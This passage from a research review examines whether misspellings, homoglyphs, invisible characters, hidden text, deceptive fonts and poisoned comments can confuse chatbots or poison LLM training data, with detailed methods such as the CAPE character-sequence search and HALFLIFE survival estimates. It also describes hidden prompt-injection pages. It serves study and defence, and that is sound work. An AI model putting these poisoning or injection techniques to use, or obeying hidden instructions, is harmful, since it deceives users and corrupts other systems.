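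ExpShield assumes a developer who ignores crawling rules but makes no special effort to defeat protection. Liu and colleagues think such a developer has good reasons to discard marked pages, which they call a "win-win", because doing so keeps the training data clean and avoids the legal risk of using text without permission.

Having the text discarded should satisfy a translator who only wants to be left out of a training set. It won't satisfy Pickering or the developer of Poison Fountain, who want their nonsense to reach the model. Poisoners need alterations that are hard to detect, but an author who wants to be left out may do best with obvious ones.

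The weak point in this view is that a developer can clean a page and keep it, in which case its author has gained nothing. Liu and colleagues expect developers to find discarding simpler, but deleting zero-width spaces also takes only a simple rule. Discarding every page with invisible characters would also remove unaltered pages, since Persian, for example, uses such a character inside words.

Even when poisoned or altered text gets a page discarded from training data, this doesn't affect older copies or chatbots that read the page live. A robots.txt rule is just as effective against crawlers that obey it.

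### Where the three views disagree

The disagreement between poisoners, their critics and authors who only want to be left out depends on several factual questions:

1. Can models understand misspelled and scrambled text? If they can, changing the visible words won't stop a chatbot from using the page.
2. Do invisible characters and hidden text confuse a model that reads a page to answer a question? Critics expect companies to strip them out first.
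3. When developers clean their data, do they discard altered pages, repair them or keep them unchanged? Poisoners need their pages to stay in. Authors who want to be left out lose if developers repair theirs.
4. Does nonsense that survives cleaning make a model less capable, and how much of it would that take?
5. If an altered page stays in the training data, does the model learn the original text anyway?
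6. Can a few poisoned pages change what a model says about a subject, even if its general ability stays the same?

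## Can models read misspelled and scrambled text?

Experiments show that chatbots can largely read altered text about as well as a person would when it is ordinary prose, and the strongest models have been able to since 2023. This supports critics of misspelling over its proponents, who hope that a chatbot won't understand an altered page. Models do worse when the altered text contains a calculation, and replacing a single digit with an unusual character can mislead them.

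### Scrambled Bench

*Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2023) introduced Scrambled Bench, a set of tests built mainly from news published between March and August 2023, which the models were unlikely to have memorised. Its two tasks were to restore a scrambled sentence and to answer a multiple-choice question using a scrambled news extract.

The researchers shuffled all the letters in 20%, 50% or 100% of the words. In two milder versions, they kept the first letter of each word in place, or both the first and the last. They never altered numbers. At the hardest level, "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters Tournament" became "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs ermtnoTuna".

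They scored the restored sentences by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Suppose the original is "the dog ran home" and the scrambled version is "hte dgo ran hmoe". Each swapped pair of letters takes two edits to fix, so the distance is 6. If a model restores this as "the dog ran hope", one wrong letter remains and the distance is 1. The model has removed five sixths of the damage, a recovery rate of 83%:

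$$\text{recovery rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{edit distance from original to restored text}}{\text{edit distance from original to scrambled text}}$$

When every word was fully scrambled, GPT-4 cut the average distance to about 5 edits per sentence, a recovery rate of just over 95%. The other models did much worse.

| Model | Recovery, first and last letters kept | Recovery, all letters scrambled | Answers correct, normal extract | Answers correct, all letters scrambled | Answers correct, random letters |
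|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7% | 95.9% | 97.7% | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 90.8% | 77.9% | 97.1% | 81.8% | 52.6% |
| text-davinci-003 | 82.4% | 18.6% | 93.9% | 77.5% | 54.9% |
| Falcon-180b | 82.7% | below 0 | 84.7% | 65.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-2-70b | 71.3% | below 0 | 88.4% | 67.9% | 57.2% |

A recovery rate below zero means that the model's attempts were further from the original than the scrambled text was. The last column shows how often each model answered correctly when the researchers replaced the words with random letters, which made the extract practically useless. With a fully scrambled extract, Falcon-180b scored only about 8 points higher than it did with random letters, so it was getting little from the text. GPT-4 scored 31 points higher.

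GPT-4 could also reason about scrambled text. On a set of multiple-choice maths problems, its accuracy fell only from 66.9% to 64.2% when Cao and colleagues scrambled every word of the question. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell from 52.8% to 29.9%.

### How a model tells "form" from "from"

People can often read words whose inner letters are out of order, an ability known as typoglycemia. This seems odd because scrambling can make different words identical. For example, swapping the middle letters of "form" produces "from", even though the first and last letters stay fixed.

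Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, counted how many words become indistinguishable from another word when their letter order is lost. They used the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words of English. Of its 1,094,782 distinct words, 1,372 (0.12%) become indistinguishable when only the order of the inner letters is lost, and 13,904 (1.27%) when the order of all the letters is lost.

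These percentages understate the problem because some of the ambiguous words are very common. Multiplying the number of ambiguous words by their average frequency gives about 2.5 million occurrences when the inner letters are scrambled, or one word in 40 of the text. When all the letters are scrambled, the estimate is about 36 million, more than a third of the text. A reader of fully scrambled English therefore has to resolve an ambiguity in almost every sentence, such as whether a word is "how" or "who".

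When a scrambled word could be more than one real word, a model can usually pick the right one from context. Sperduti and Moreo hid each ambiguous word and had BERT, an older and much smaller language model, pick which of the possible words fitted the sentence best. It chose correctly 96.6% of the time for words with scrambled inner letters and 97.0% for fully scrambled words. Some of this success probably comes from favouring the more common word, since "with" is nearly always a better guess than "whit". BERT did badly when both words were plausible. It was right only 39% of the time on "spectre" and "sceptre", and it replaced "there" with "three" in "could you give me your number there?"

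BERT received the rest of each sentence unscrambled, so this experiment shows that the context contains enough information, not that chatbots use it. *Word Form Matters* (Chenxi Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama models hardly used the context. The researchers scrambled one long word in a passage, such as "relationship" into "relatinioshp", and measured how closely the model's internal representation of it matched that of the intact word, with 1 being a perfect match. By the network's last layer, the match was close to 1 when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, but only about 0.5 when all of them were. Hiding all the other words in the sentence barely changed either score.

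The two findings can be reconciled because Chenxi Wang and colleagues used only words of ten letters or more, few of which share all their letters with another word. A model can identify "relatinioshp" from its letters alone, but it needs the surrounding sentence to choose between "form" and "from".

### What ordinary typos cost

More recent studies have mostly damaged text less than Scrambled Bench did, but some found larger losses. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one letter in 10% of the words in a prompt. They either replaced the letter with one from a neighbouring key, as in "expkains", or swapped it with the next letter, as in "meltde". BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage, and GSM8K contains school maths word problems.

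| Model | Test | No typos | Wrong key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BoolQ | 83.4% | 72.3% | 75.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 69.8% | 51.8% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | BoolQ | 87.8% | 80.3% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | GSM8K | 84.5% | 70.6% | 56.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | BoolQ | 88% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | GSM8K | 95% | 90% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | Average of four tests | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |

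Llama-3.3-70B answered questions about a passage, from a test called BoolQ, just as well with typos as without them, but typos lowered its maths score by as much as 16 points. Answering questions about a passage is much closer to what a chatbot does with a web page than solving maths problems is. The smaller models lost accuracy on both tests, though they still answered most of the BoolQ questions correctly.

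Much of the damage in maths came from changed numbers. Zhu and colleagues looked at problems that four small models had solved when the text had no typos. When swapped characters affected a number, the models got 77% of these problems wrong, compared with 33% when no number was affected. This is partly a flaw in the test, because a swap that turns 14 into 41 gives the problem a different answer, and a person who had never seen the original would be marked wrong too.

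The same researchers then took maths problems containing an irrelevant sentence and put typos either in that sentence or in an equally long passage that mattered to the answer. Accuracy fell by 21.0 points when the typos were in the relevant passage and by 2.5 points, which could be chance, when they were in the irrelevant sentence. Typos therefore do most harm to information that appears once and that a reader can't work out from the rest of the text. Most essays repeat and explain their main points, so scattered typos are unlikely to hide them, but they are more likely to hide a date or a price.

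Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, left all numbers intact and found much smaller losses. They tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Typos from hitting a neighbouring key lowered accuracy on GSM8K by an average of 4.2 points, and swapped letters lowered it by 1.9. Accuracy hardly changed until about 12% of the words contained an error, then dropped steeply, by 30 to 40 points once every word did. Several errors in one word did more harm than the same number spread across different words. Three errors in each of 20% of the words did about twice as much harm as one error in each of 50%.

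Models also read altered text better when the original letters are still there. When Hu and colleagues altered 15.7% of the characters, replacing letters lowered performance by 23.8 points, while swapping or doubling them lowered it by 2.4. Scrambling is therefore a fairly weak way to hide a word, because it keeps every letter.

### Does more reasoning help?

Some models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to work out what a misspelled question means. Hu and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on 164 maths problems. Replacing letters at random lowered the model's score by 7.3 points when it answered without the extra reasoning, but caused no measurable loss when it reasoned first.

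Zhu and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-5.4. Wrong keys lowered its score by 9.3 points with reasoning turned off and 14.7 points with it turned on. The treatment of numbers may explain some of this, since a model can work out that "expkains" should be "explains" but not that 41 should be 14. It is unlikely to explain everything, because only one of the four tests was arithmetic. Both results come from small samples, so it isn't clear whether extra reasoning generally helps models with typos.

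Correcting the spelling first is less reliable than critics tend to assume. In one of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, a spell-checker recovered 30% of the accuracy that Llama-3.1-8B had lost to wrong-key typos on BoolQ, but it lowered accuracy further when letters were swapped. Asking the model to correct the text itself cut its accuracy on BoolQ from 73% to 13%, because it rewrote parts of the passage that the question depended on. GPT-4 restored sentences far better in Scrambled Bench, so a company that wanted to repair misspelled pages would need to choose its model carefully.

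### Differences between languages and models

Typos lower models' scores more in some languages than in others. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open models in 12 languages, again leaving numbers intact. With typos in 10% of the words, the Qwen models' average score fell from 62.3 to 58.8 in English and from 38.3 to 31.6 in Bengali. The Gemma models' average fell from 57.3 to 50.5 in Russian but rose slightly in English, probably by chance. The same number of misspellings may therefore have more effect in Bengali or Russian than in English, at least on open models of this size.

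Realistic typos also did less harm than random ones. Zhao and colleagues tested one small Gemma model in four languages, comparing typos a person might make on a real keyboard with random ones that ignored its layout. With typos in 70% of words, the model solved 38.8% of maths problems when the typos were realistic and 12.0% when they were random. The gap was much smaller on a reading comprehension test, at 61.9% against 56.2%. The researchers suggest that models have already seen many ordinary typos in pre-training.

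Typos can affect models of similar size very differently. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared 41 open models at sorting users' requests into categories. Qwen2-7B scored highest on clean text, but typos reduced its accuracy nearly nine times as much as they reduced Qwen2.5-7B's. In *LANTERN* (2026), another set of robustness tests, character errors lowered Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy by 10.6% on one task, while two other models improved slightly on a reasoning test. An owner who tries a misspelled page on one chatbot therefore learns little about how well another will read it.

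Even a small loss can matter to a company that needs a reliable system. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) measured an average loss of only 0.7 to 2.2 points when 10% to 20% of the words contained typos or mixed errors. But developers of such systems often accept only answers above a confidence threshold, chosen to guarantee, say, 95% accuracy. A threshold chosen on clean text no longer guaranteed that accuracy on text with errors.

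### Typos in search-and-answer systems

If a question is misspelled, a chatbot that searches for pages before answering may retrieve the wrong ones. *QE-RAG* (2025) tested this by adding keyboard slips, spelling mistakes and confusions between similar-looking characters to six sets of questions. Existing search-and-answer systems performed poorly. Correcting the question first, or training the search component on misspelled questions, reduced the drop in performance.

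These errors were in the user's question, but a heavily misspelled page might cause the same trouble if its words no longer match what people search for. That would keep some chatbots from using the page, but it could also hide the page from people who rely on search engines.

### Look-alike characters

Many letters and digits look almost identical to other characters in Unicode, the standard list of characters that computers use. For example, a Cyrillic "а" looks like a Latin "a", but a tokeniser treats them as different characters. In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) hoped to use such characters to stop students from pasting their homework into chatbots.

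In their first attempts, the researchers replaced nearly every character in a well-known problem about irrational numbers, until people had difficulty reading it, but ChatGPT and Gemini still answered correctly. The problem appears in many textbooks, so the models could probably recognise it from a few remaining clues. When the researchers deleted an important word, the models put it back without comment.

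The researchers then exploited this tendency. They changed "the product of x and y" in the problem to "the product of 7x and y", writing the 7 as a look-alike that people could read but the chatbots couldn't identify. ChatGPT solved the textbook version, without the 7. In another problem, the researchers changed an 8-gallon jug to a 6-gallon one, using a look-alike 6, and Gemini answered as if the jug held 8 gallons.

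Alexander and colleagues misled both chatbots on all 69 problems they tried, changing about three characters on average. They could keep trying until a change worked, but they usually needed only one or two attempts. Using more look-alikes sometimes helped the model. When they replaced four digits in one formula with the same look-alike, ChatGPT read it as π each time and solved the rest of the problem consistently.

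A website owner could use this trick to hide an unexpected number from a chatbot, but not the meaning of an essay. It would probably work best where the model would already predict a different number, as with the jug. A company could defeat it by reading the text from a screenshot or by converting known look-alike characters to their normal forms.

### What this means for þ

None of these studies tested writing þ for "th", but their results suggest it is very unlikely to confuse a capable model. GPT-4 could read text in which every word was scrambled, and þ is a much milder and more regular change.

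The words that þ changes most often, such as "the" and "with", are among the least informative. Hu and colleagues found that deleting articles and prepositions barely changed accuracy, so a model can presumably also cope with "þe" in place of "the".

### Do people or models fail first?

An internet meme, wrongly credited to Cambridge University, claims that people can read a word easily as long as its first and last letters are in place. The psychological research that Sperduti and Moreo review partly supports this, but also shows that scrambling the inner letters makes reading harder. Cao and colleagues consider fully scrambled text a serious challenge for people, though they didn't test human readers. Zhao and colleagues showed people sentences with typos in up to 70% of the words, but asked only whether the errors looked natural.

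These experiments suggest that people can usually read words with scrambled inner letters and begin to struggle when the first and last letters move too, but they don't establish an exact level of noise at which people stop understanding. GPT-4 could already read text beyond that point in 2023. A writer who scrambles an essay until a strong model can't follow it will probably make it unreadable to most people first.

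Weaker models can fail on text with far fewer changes. One wrong letter in every ten words would hardly trouble a person, but it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on questions about a passage by 11 points. Look-alike digits are the only visible change to a page's text in these studies that clearly made leading chatbots fail while people could still read it.

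## Do invisible characters and hidden text confuse a model reading a page?

Misspelling a page badly enough to confuse a strong chatbot also makes the page hard for people to read, so some website owners prefer changes that visitors can't see. They insert invisible characters, hide extra text with the page's styling, or use a font that displays different letters from those in the page's code.

A few invisible characters inserted at random have almost no effect on a model that reads the page to answer a question. A carefully chosen sequence of them can ruin the model's summary of the page, but simple text clean-up would probably remove the characters. Hidden text doesn't protect an article, because models often read both the hidden text and the article. Special fonts have fooled many chatbots, but not agents that look at a picture of the page.

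### How CAPE searches for damaging characters

The best evidence that invisible characters can confuse a model comes from CAPE, a method Wang developed to disrupt agents' summaries of long pages. CAPE inserts a run of invisible characters, a twentieth as long as the text, at one point in the page. The page looks practically the same on screen, but the agent's summary is wrong.

Most sequences of invisible characters are harmless, so CAPE has to search for damaging ones.

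1. It starts with two small open models, Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, because it can see the probability they give to every possible next token. It tries many sequences and keeps those that disrupt these predictions most. It also records what the best sequences have in common, such as short fragments that recur and the positions in the text where they work best.
2. It breeds new sequences from the best ones by recombining their parts and making small changes. It keeps 64 sequences at a time and runs for up to 12 rounds.
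3. In each round, a small ranking program picks eight sequences, and CAPE tries them on the model it wants to disrupt, such as GPT-4.1. The ranking program learns from the results which kinds of sequence work on that model. CAPE makes at most 100 of these attempts per document and keeps the best sequence.

In the first stage, CAPE looks for the sequence with the highest score on this formula:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[H_t + 0.75\log J_t - 0.30\log N_t\right]$$

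CAPE adds a fixed string of tokens after the text and calculates the score over $T$ positions in that string. $H_t$ is the entropy of the model's prediction at position $t$, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more tokens. $J_t$ is the total probability of junk, such as stray symbols and control characters, and $N_t$ is the total probability of tokens that are common in normal summaries. A high score means the model's predictions are uncertain and it is unusually likely to produce junk.

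### What CAPE did to summaries

Wang checked which facts and other important details from the source could be recovered from each summary, and compared the result with that for a summary of the unaltered text. As a control, Wang inserted the same number of invisible characters at random. The table gives the percentage of key information lost.

| Model and content | Random characters | Best sequence from the small open models | Full search |
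|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, long texts | 1.4% | 30.7% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4.1, dialogues | 1.3% | 28.2% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4.1, code | 0.8% | 19.4% | 40.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, long texts | 0.9% | 25.3% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, dialogues | 0.8% | 20.8% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, code | 0.6% | 15.1% | 34.1% |

The random and optimised sequences were the same length and used the same set of characters, so the damage must come from the particular order that CAPE finds. Repeating a fixed zero-width sequence did no better than random characters. Scattering zero-width spaces through an article should therefore have practically no effect on a chatbot's summary.

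On long texts, sequences that CAPE found using only the small open models had about half the effect of those from the full search. An owner could produce such sequences without sending anything to OpenAI or Google.

The damage carried over to tasks that depended on the summary. Wang used LangGraph, a popular framework, to build an agent that condensed a text and then answered questions from its notes. The full search lowered the agent's accuracy by 59.7%, compared with 2.1% for random characters. These are relative losses, so an agent that normally got 80 out of 100 questions right would get about 32 after the full search. The success rate of GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant, fell by only 16.4% on coding tasks, although 38.5% of its outputs contained broken or malformed code.

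One of Wang's examples is a conversation about how to train a dialogue system. Summarizing the unaltered conversation, the model correctly reported that a method called PPO should not be the main one. After CAPE inserted 391 invisible characters, the summary described a satellite irrigation scheduler, recommended PPO as the only main method and broke off into strings of symbols. It also contained the lines "Do not preserve meaning. Introduce contradictions." The inserted characters don't spell out any instruction, so this output is very strange and a good reason for another team to repeat the experiment.

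### Invisible characters after every letter

Random invisible characters can seriously confuse a model if there are enough of them. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop students from pasting exam questions into chatbots. They put one, two or three random invisible characters after every visible character and space, which is 20 to 60 times as many as CAPE uses. The table shows how many school maths problems each model solved.

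| Model | No invisible characters | One per visible character | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 82.2% | 61.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved most of the problems when three quarters of the characters in front of it were noise. Llama-3.1-70B failed almost completely.

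An invisible character splits a word into more tokens and adds tokens that mean nothing. Zhuo and colleagues separated these effects by splitting the problems into single characters without adding any noise. Llama-3.1-70B still solved 88.3% of them, and Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 93.0%. Most of the damage therefore came from the added tokens. More varied noise also did more damage. Qwen3-30B solved 67.1% of the problems when the noise was a single repeated character, but 2.2% when the researchers drew from all 256 characters in their set.

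These results may understate the effect on a web page, because maths problems are short. Adding irrelevant background to the start of each problem did not lower Qwen3-30B's accuracy on unaltered text. But when an invisible character followed every visible one, adding the longest background cut its accuracy from 57.5% to 22.3%. On the other hand, invisible characters probably do less harm when a model reads an essay than when it solves a maths problem, just as typos do.

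Telling a model about the invisible characters helped. Without extra reasoning, Qwen3-30B solved 43.4% of the problems that had one invisible character per visible one. It solved 66.0% when told to remove the meaningless characters, and 78.8% when shown an example of how to do so.

### Would CAPE work on a real website?

An owner can't know which model will read a page, so Wang tested a combination of four sequences, one each for GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash, the LangGraph agent and Copilot. The combined sequence made all four systems lose between 34.2% and 57.1% of the key information. But it was a fifth as long as the text, and finding it could take 400 attempts per document. An owner with 500 articles might need 200,000 attempts, and would probably have to repeat some of them after editing an article or when companies released new models. OpenAI and Google have already replaced the models Wang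 tested.

CAPE also depends on the system condensing the page. It worked against several condensing methods, including programs that delete a text's less informative words. But a short page may go into a model's context whole, and Wang's main experiments don't show whether CAPE would disrupt a chatbot's answers about such a page.

A more serious problem is that anyone can delete the characters. Wang assumes that the agent passes the text to the summariser unchanged, and leaves to future research the case where a company cleans the text first. CAPE only adds characters, so a program that deleted them would recover the original text exactly, and the model would write its normal summary.

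Wang objects that deleting invisible characters by default could damage legitimate content, such as code. Deleting all of them would do so, since Persian and many emoji need some. But these uses normally involve one or a few at a time, whereas CAPE inserts a long unbroken run, 391 characters in Wang's example. A program could delete only long runs and leave almost all legitimate text alone. Zhuo and colleagues' pattern is just as easy to recognise, because their text contains at least as many invisible characters as visible ones.

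Companies don't always do this clean-up. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested models on messages written entirely in invisible characters. OpenAI's models were better at decoding one kind, made from zero-width characters, and Anthropic's were better at another. The models could decode these messages only because the characters reached them.

Invisible characters also survive publication on many websites. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 130 of them on LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub, and recovered every one from all four. In PDFs, at most 20 of the characters both stayed invisible and could be recovered, and only two did with the Helvetica font.

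CAPE could therefore work today against an agent that doesn't clean its input. But if many websites adopted it, companies would have a good reason to add a few lines of code that defeat it.

### A fake historian in an AI summary

Web designers can hide text in many ways. *PhantomLint* (2025), which presents a tool for detecting hidden instructions in documents, describes hiding text by matching its colour to the background, using a tiny font or placing it behind an image.

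*How I Rickrolled an AI* tested whether AI services would repeat hidden text. The author made a web page about George Washington and added false information that visitors couldn't see, changing it from one version to the next.

The first version used more than 30 tricks, including hidden commands to the model. ChatGPT identified the page as a test and described the tricks instead of obeying the commands. The second version had the false information only in places such as code comments and page descriptions. None of it appeared in ChatGPT's summary, probably because the system removed those parts before passing the text to the model.

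The author then wrote paragraphs in the style of a history journal and placed them far off-screen. The paragraphs described the work of a historian named "R. Astley", a reference to the singer of "Never Gonna Give You Up". The summariser tldrthis.com presented him as a real scholar. ChatGPT identified the joke, but when the author asked about Astley, it listed every hidden passage on the page.

In a later version, the historian was named "Dr. Eleanor Whitfield", and her four principles of command were phrases from the song, such as "Never Give Up". The service generated five study questions about Washington, all based on Whitfield's principles, and answered them as if she were real. ChatGPT flagged the scholarship as apparently invented but didn't detect the song.

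The author later writes that ChatGPT filters out off-screen text, but this contradicts the test, where ChatGPT listed the hidden passages. The test is better evidence, at least for the version of ChatGPT the author used.

Results like this show that the model read the page, although people sometimes cite them as a success for poisoning. The service had to take in the text to repeat Whitfield's principles, and it also applied them to real events in Washington's career. Hiding false paragraphs in an article can change what an AI service says about the article, but it doesn't stop the service from using it.

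Hidden text is more useful for detecting copying than for confusing a model. If an invented name from the hidden text appears in an AI summary, the service has almost certainly used the page. The author also recommends this use but warns that a student might believe the false information.

Instructions can reach a model in the same way. Schneier on Security's *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* describes a document in which the researcher Bargury hid a 300-word prompt for ChatGPT in tiny white text. In his demonstration, ChatGPT also reads the hidden prompt when a user asks it to summarise a meeting. But ChatGPT's response to the Washington page suggests that obvious commands are a poor choice for a website owner, because a model may recognise and ignore them.

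### Fonts that display different letters

A font is a set of drawings, one for each character code. The code for "a" normally produces a drawing of an "a", but a font's designer can assign any drawing to any code. A font can therefore make a page show people different text from the text in its source, as ShieldFont does.

LayerX, a security company, tested a page like this on 11 AI assistants in December 2025, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The page's code contained readable fan fiction about a video game and a block of apparent gibberish. The font displayed the gibberish as instructions to visitors, while the page's styling shrank the fan fiction and hid it against the background. Following the instructions would give an attacker control of the visitor's computer. LayerX asked the assistants whether the page was safe, and all 11 missed the instructions and said it was.

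LayerX sells protection against this kind of attack and tested only one page, but its result is easy to explain. The assistants processed the page's code without displaying it, so they could not detect what the font did. An essay encoded the same way would probably have been unreadable to them too.

More capable agents can get around a font that shows readable words while the underlying text is gibberish. Tritium's *Noroboto*, an article by a developer of legal software, describes a test with contracts in Word and PDF format. In an early version, each letter had one secret code, and ChatGPT 5.5 solved it as a simple cipher. The testers then gave each letter four codes and switched between them at random. This seemed to defeat the codebreaking, but the leading models displayed the document and read the words from an image of it. Some free models couldn't read the document at all and made up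 its contents, including one that named Google as a party to the contract.

The leading models did much worse when the code contained believable text. The testers made a contract that said "Maryland" on the page but "Delaware" in the code. Given the Word version, every system they tried reported that Delaware law applied, and most made the same mistake with the PDF. Tritium suggests that agents skip the extra step of displaying a document if its text already looks normal.

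A font that hides plausible but false words is therefore likely to work better than one that hides gibberish. But it has a serious disadvantage for authors who want to be quoted correctly. A chatbot might say that it can't read an essay if it finds gibberish, but it will probably attribute a believable false version to the author.

Companies could detect these fonts without reading every page from a screenshot. Tritium's solution draws a font's letters and digits, reads them with OCR and compares the results with their character codes. A font that draws an "M" for the code of a "D" fails the test. A company could check each font once and save the result, so detection would take little work even if thousands of websites used the same font.

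### Agents that read screenshots

Some agents rely on how a page looks. According to *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, ChatGPT Agent seems to work mainly from screenshots, and Skyvern, another agent, also relies on vision. Crawl4AI, a tool for collecting content, mostly reads the page's code. Changes that visitors can't see don't affect an agent that works only from screenshots, so to confuse one, an owner has to make the visible words harder to read.

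Salaun, Ayon and colleagues (2026, *AIRRI*) tried this with university assignments. They turned the text into images, spaced the letters widely, made some letters fainter than others and laid stripes over the page. They then ran the images through three OCR programs and asked ChatGPT to complete the assignments from the resulting text. They counted a partly correct answer as half a failure.

| OCR program | Wrong words, normal image | Wrong words, altered image | ChatGPT's failures, normal image | ChatGPT's failures, altered image |
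|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyOCR | 24.9% | 96.7% | 5.6% | 22.2% |
| GOT-OCR2 | 63.3% | 61.9% | 11.1% | 44.4% |
| Tesseract | 10.7% | 100% | 5.6% | 100% |

ChatGPT's average failure rate rose from 7.4% to 55.6%, but most of the increase came from Tesseract, an older program that couldn't read anything in the altered images. EasyOCR got nearly every word wrong, yet ChatGPT still completed most of the assignments using EasyOCR's output. This agrees with the results for scrambled text, which strong models can often reconstruct. There were only nine assignments, so one complete failure changes a score by 11 percentage points.

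The alterations may also have made the text too hard for people to read. Salaun and colleagues interviewed four experts on readability, who all found vertical stripes readable and diagonal ones unreadable. The images in the main test had stripes at a 25-degree angle. The researchers also never showed ChatGPT the images, so their results don't show how well an agent would read such a page from a screenshot.

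Nguyen and colleagues gave chatbots screenshots of altered text, and most of the alterations failed to stop them from reading it. With changed text and background colours, all four chatbots still read about 90% of the text correctly. Moving lines stopped ChatGPT completely, but the other three still read about 90%. With the most distorted font, which people rated difficult to read, three chatbots read only about 5% of the text, but Gemini read 90%.

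The exception was the blur that clears around the cursor. It stopped all four chatbots from reading the text, although people rated it easy to read. But the chatbots received still images. An agent that controls a browser could move the cursor and take a screenshot of each part.

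## Do altered and poisoned pages survive data cleaning?

In the tests so far, researchers gave altered text straight to a model. A page collected for training has to get through cleaning first, which can end in three ways:

- Cleaning removes the alteration, and the developer trains on the original text.
- The developer discards the whole page, which is enough for an author who only wants to be left out.
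- The page stays in the training data with the alteration intact, as a poisoner needs it to.

Published filters mostly remove pages that are short, repetitive, full of symbols or in the wrong language. They don't check whether a page is true, and they are poor at detecting nonsense. Lightly altered pages and fluent decoys therefore have a good chance of passing if an ordinary page of the same length would.

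| Page | Likeliest result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| þ for "th" | Kept with þ intact | Inferred from the rules |
| A few invisible characters | Kept with the characters intact | Measured for two detection methods, otherwise inferred |
| Invisible characters in nearly every word | Discarded whole | Inferred from the rules |
| Text hidden by styling | Hidden text removed if the extractor can detect it, otherwise kept | Inferred from an extractor's documentation |
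| Markov nonsense | Passes the simple rules but may rank low for quality | Inferred from the rules |
| Fluent machine-written decoys | Kept intact | Measured for machine-written websites, inferred for decoys |

### How HALFLIFE follows a poisoned comment

The best measurement of survival comes from Graf and colleagues, who studied poison that a stranger posts in the comment sections of other people's websites. Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that such a comment ends up in a training set:

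$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page takes comments}) \times P(\text{comment is extracted}) \times P(\text{page survives filtering})$$

Each probability after the first applies only to pages that passed the step before.

The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl archive. To avoid harming real websites, they replaced existing comments in copies of the pages with questions and answers that averaged 37.5 words in total. They then ran the pages through the extractor and filters used for Olmo 3. The last column below applies their survival rates to 100,000 crawled pages.

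| Step | Share that passes | Pages left out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Comment appears in the extracted text | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page passes the English filters | 40.4% | 284 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 134 |

The final figure, 0.13%, is small but about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Olmo 3's training data (0.067%). At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training set would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting.

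The 3.4% may overstate how much an attacker could poison, because it includes every page with comments. In a separate count, only 23% of such pages had a form that accepted comments without an account. An attacker might therefore get poison into about 0.03% of pages without registering anywhere.

Site owners can put whatever they like on their own pages, so the last three steps matter most for them. Of the pages whose poisoned comments reached the extracted text, 5.5% survived all the filters. The filters removed most of the others for reasons unrelated to the poison. When the researchers left the original comments in place, only 7.2% of the pages survived, and they don't consider the difference significant.

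A page with a test comment claiming that "gravity does not exist in Australia" received a quality score of 0.0030, far above the cut-off of 0.00001 for its topic. Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 repeatedly rewrite comments to help them survive cleaning, using the results of earlier attempts. This didn't significantly raise the survival rate, probably because survival depended mainly on the rest of the page.

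For the same reason, the 5.5% doesn't apply to a page that is entirely nonsense. The normal article above a poisoned comment helps the comment survive cleaning, but a page from iocaine's maze has no such article.

Adverts did not give poisoners a way to get text into Common Crawl. Of more than a million advertising slots in its pages, 93% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advert, because adverts load only when a browser runs the page's JavaScript. When the researchers opened 10,000 pages in a real browser, 5.6% of the slots contained text, but advertisers had written none of it. Decoy text that a site adds with JavaScript would presumably be missing from Common Crawl too.

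### Extraction and hidden text

Extraction matters most for text hidden by styling. Olmo 3's developers used an extractor called Resiliparse. The *HTML2Text* documentation for Resiliparse says that the extractor's main-content mode removes invisible elements "as far as they are possible to detect without rendering the page". It could detect a paragraph whose own code marks it as hidden. It would probably miss one hidden by a rule in a separate stylesheet, or one placed far off-screen, like the fake historian's work on the George Washington page.

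In the documentation's example, a link marked as hidden from screen readers appears in the ordinary output but not in the main-content output. An extractor in main-content mode might therefore drop the poison that Bailey wants to hide from screen readers and leave the developer with the clean post.

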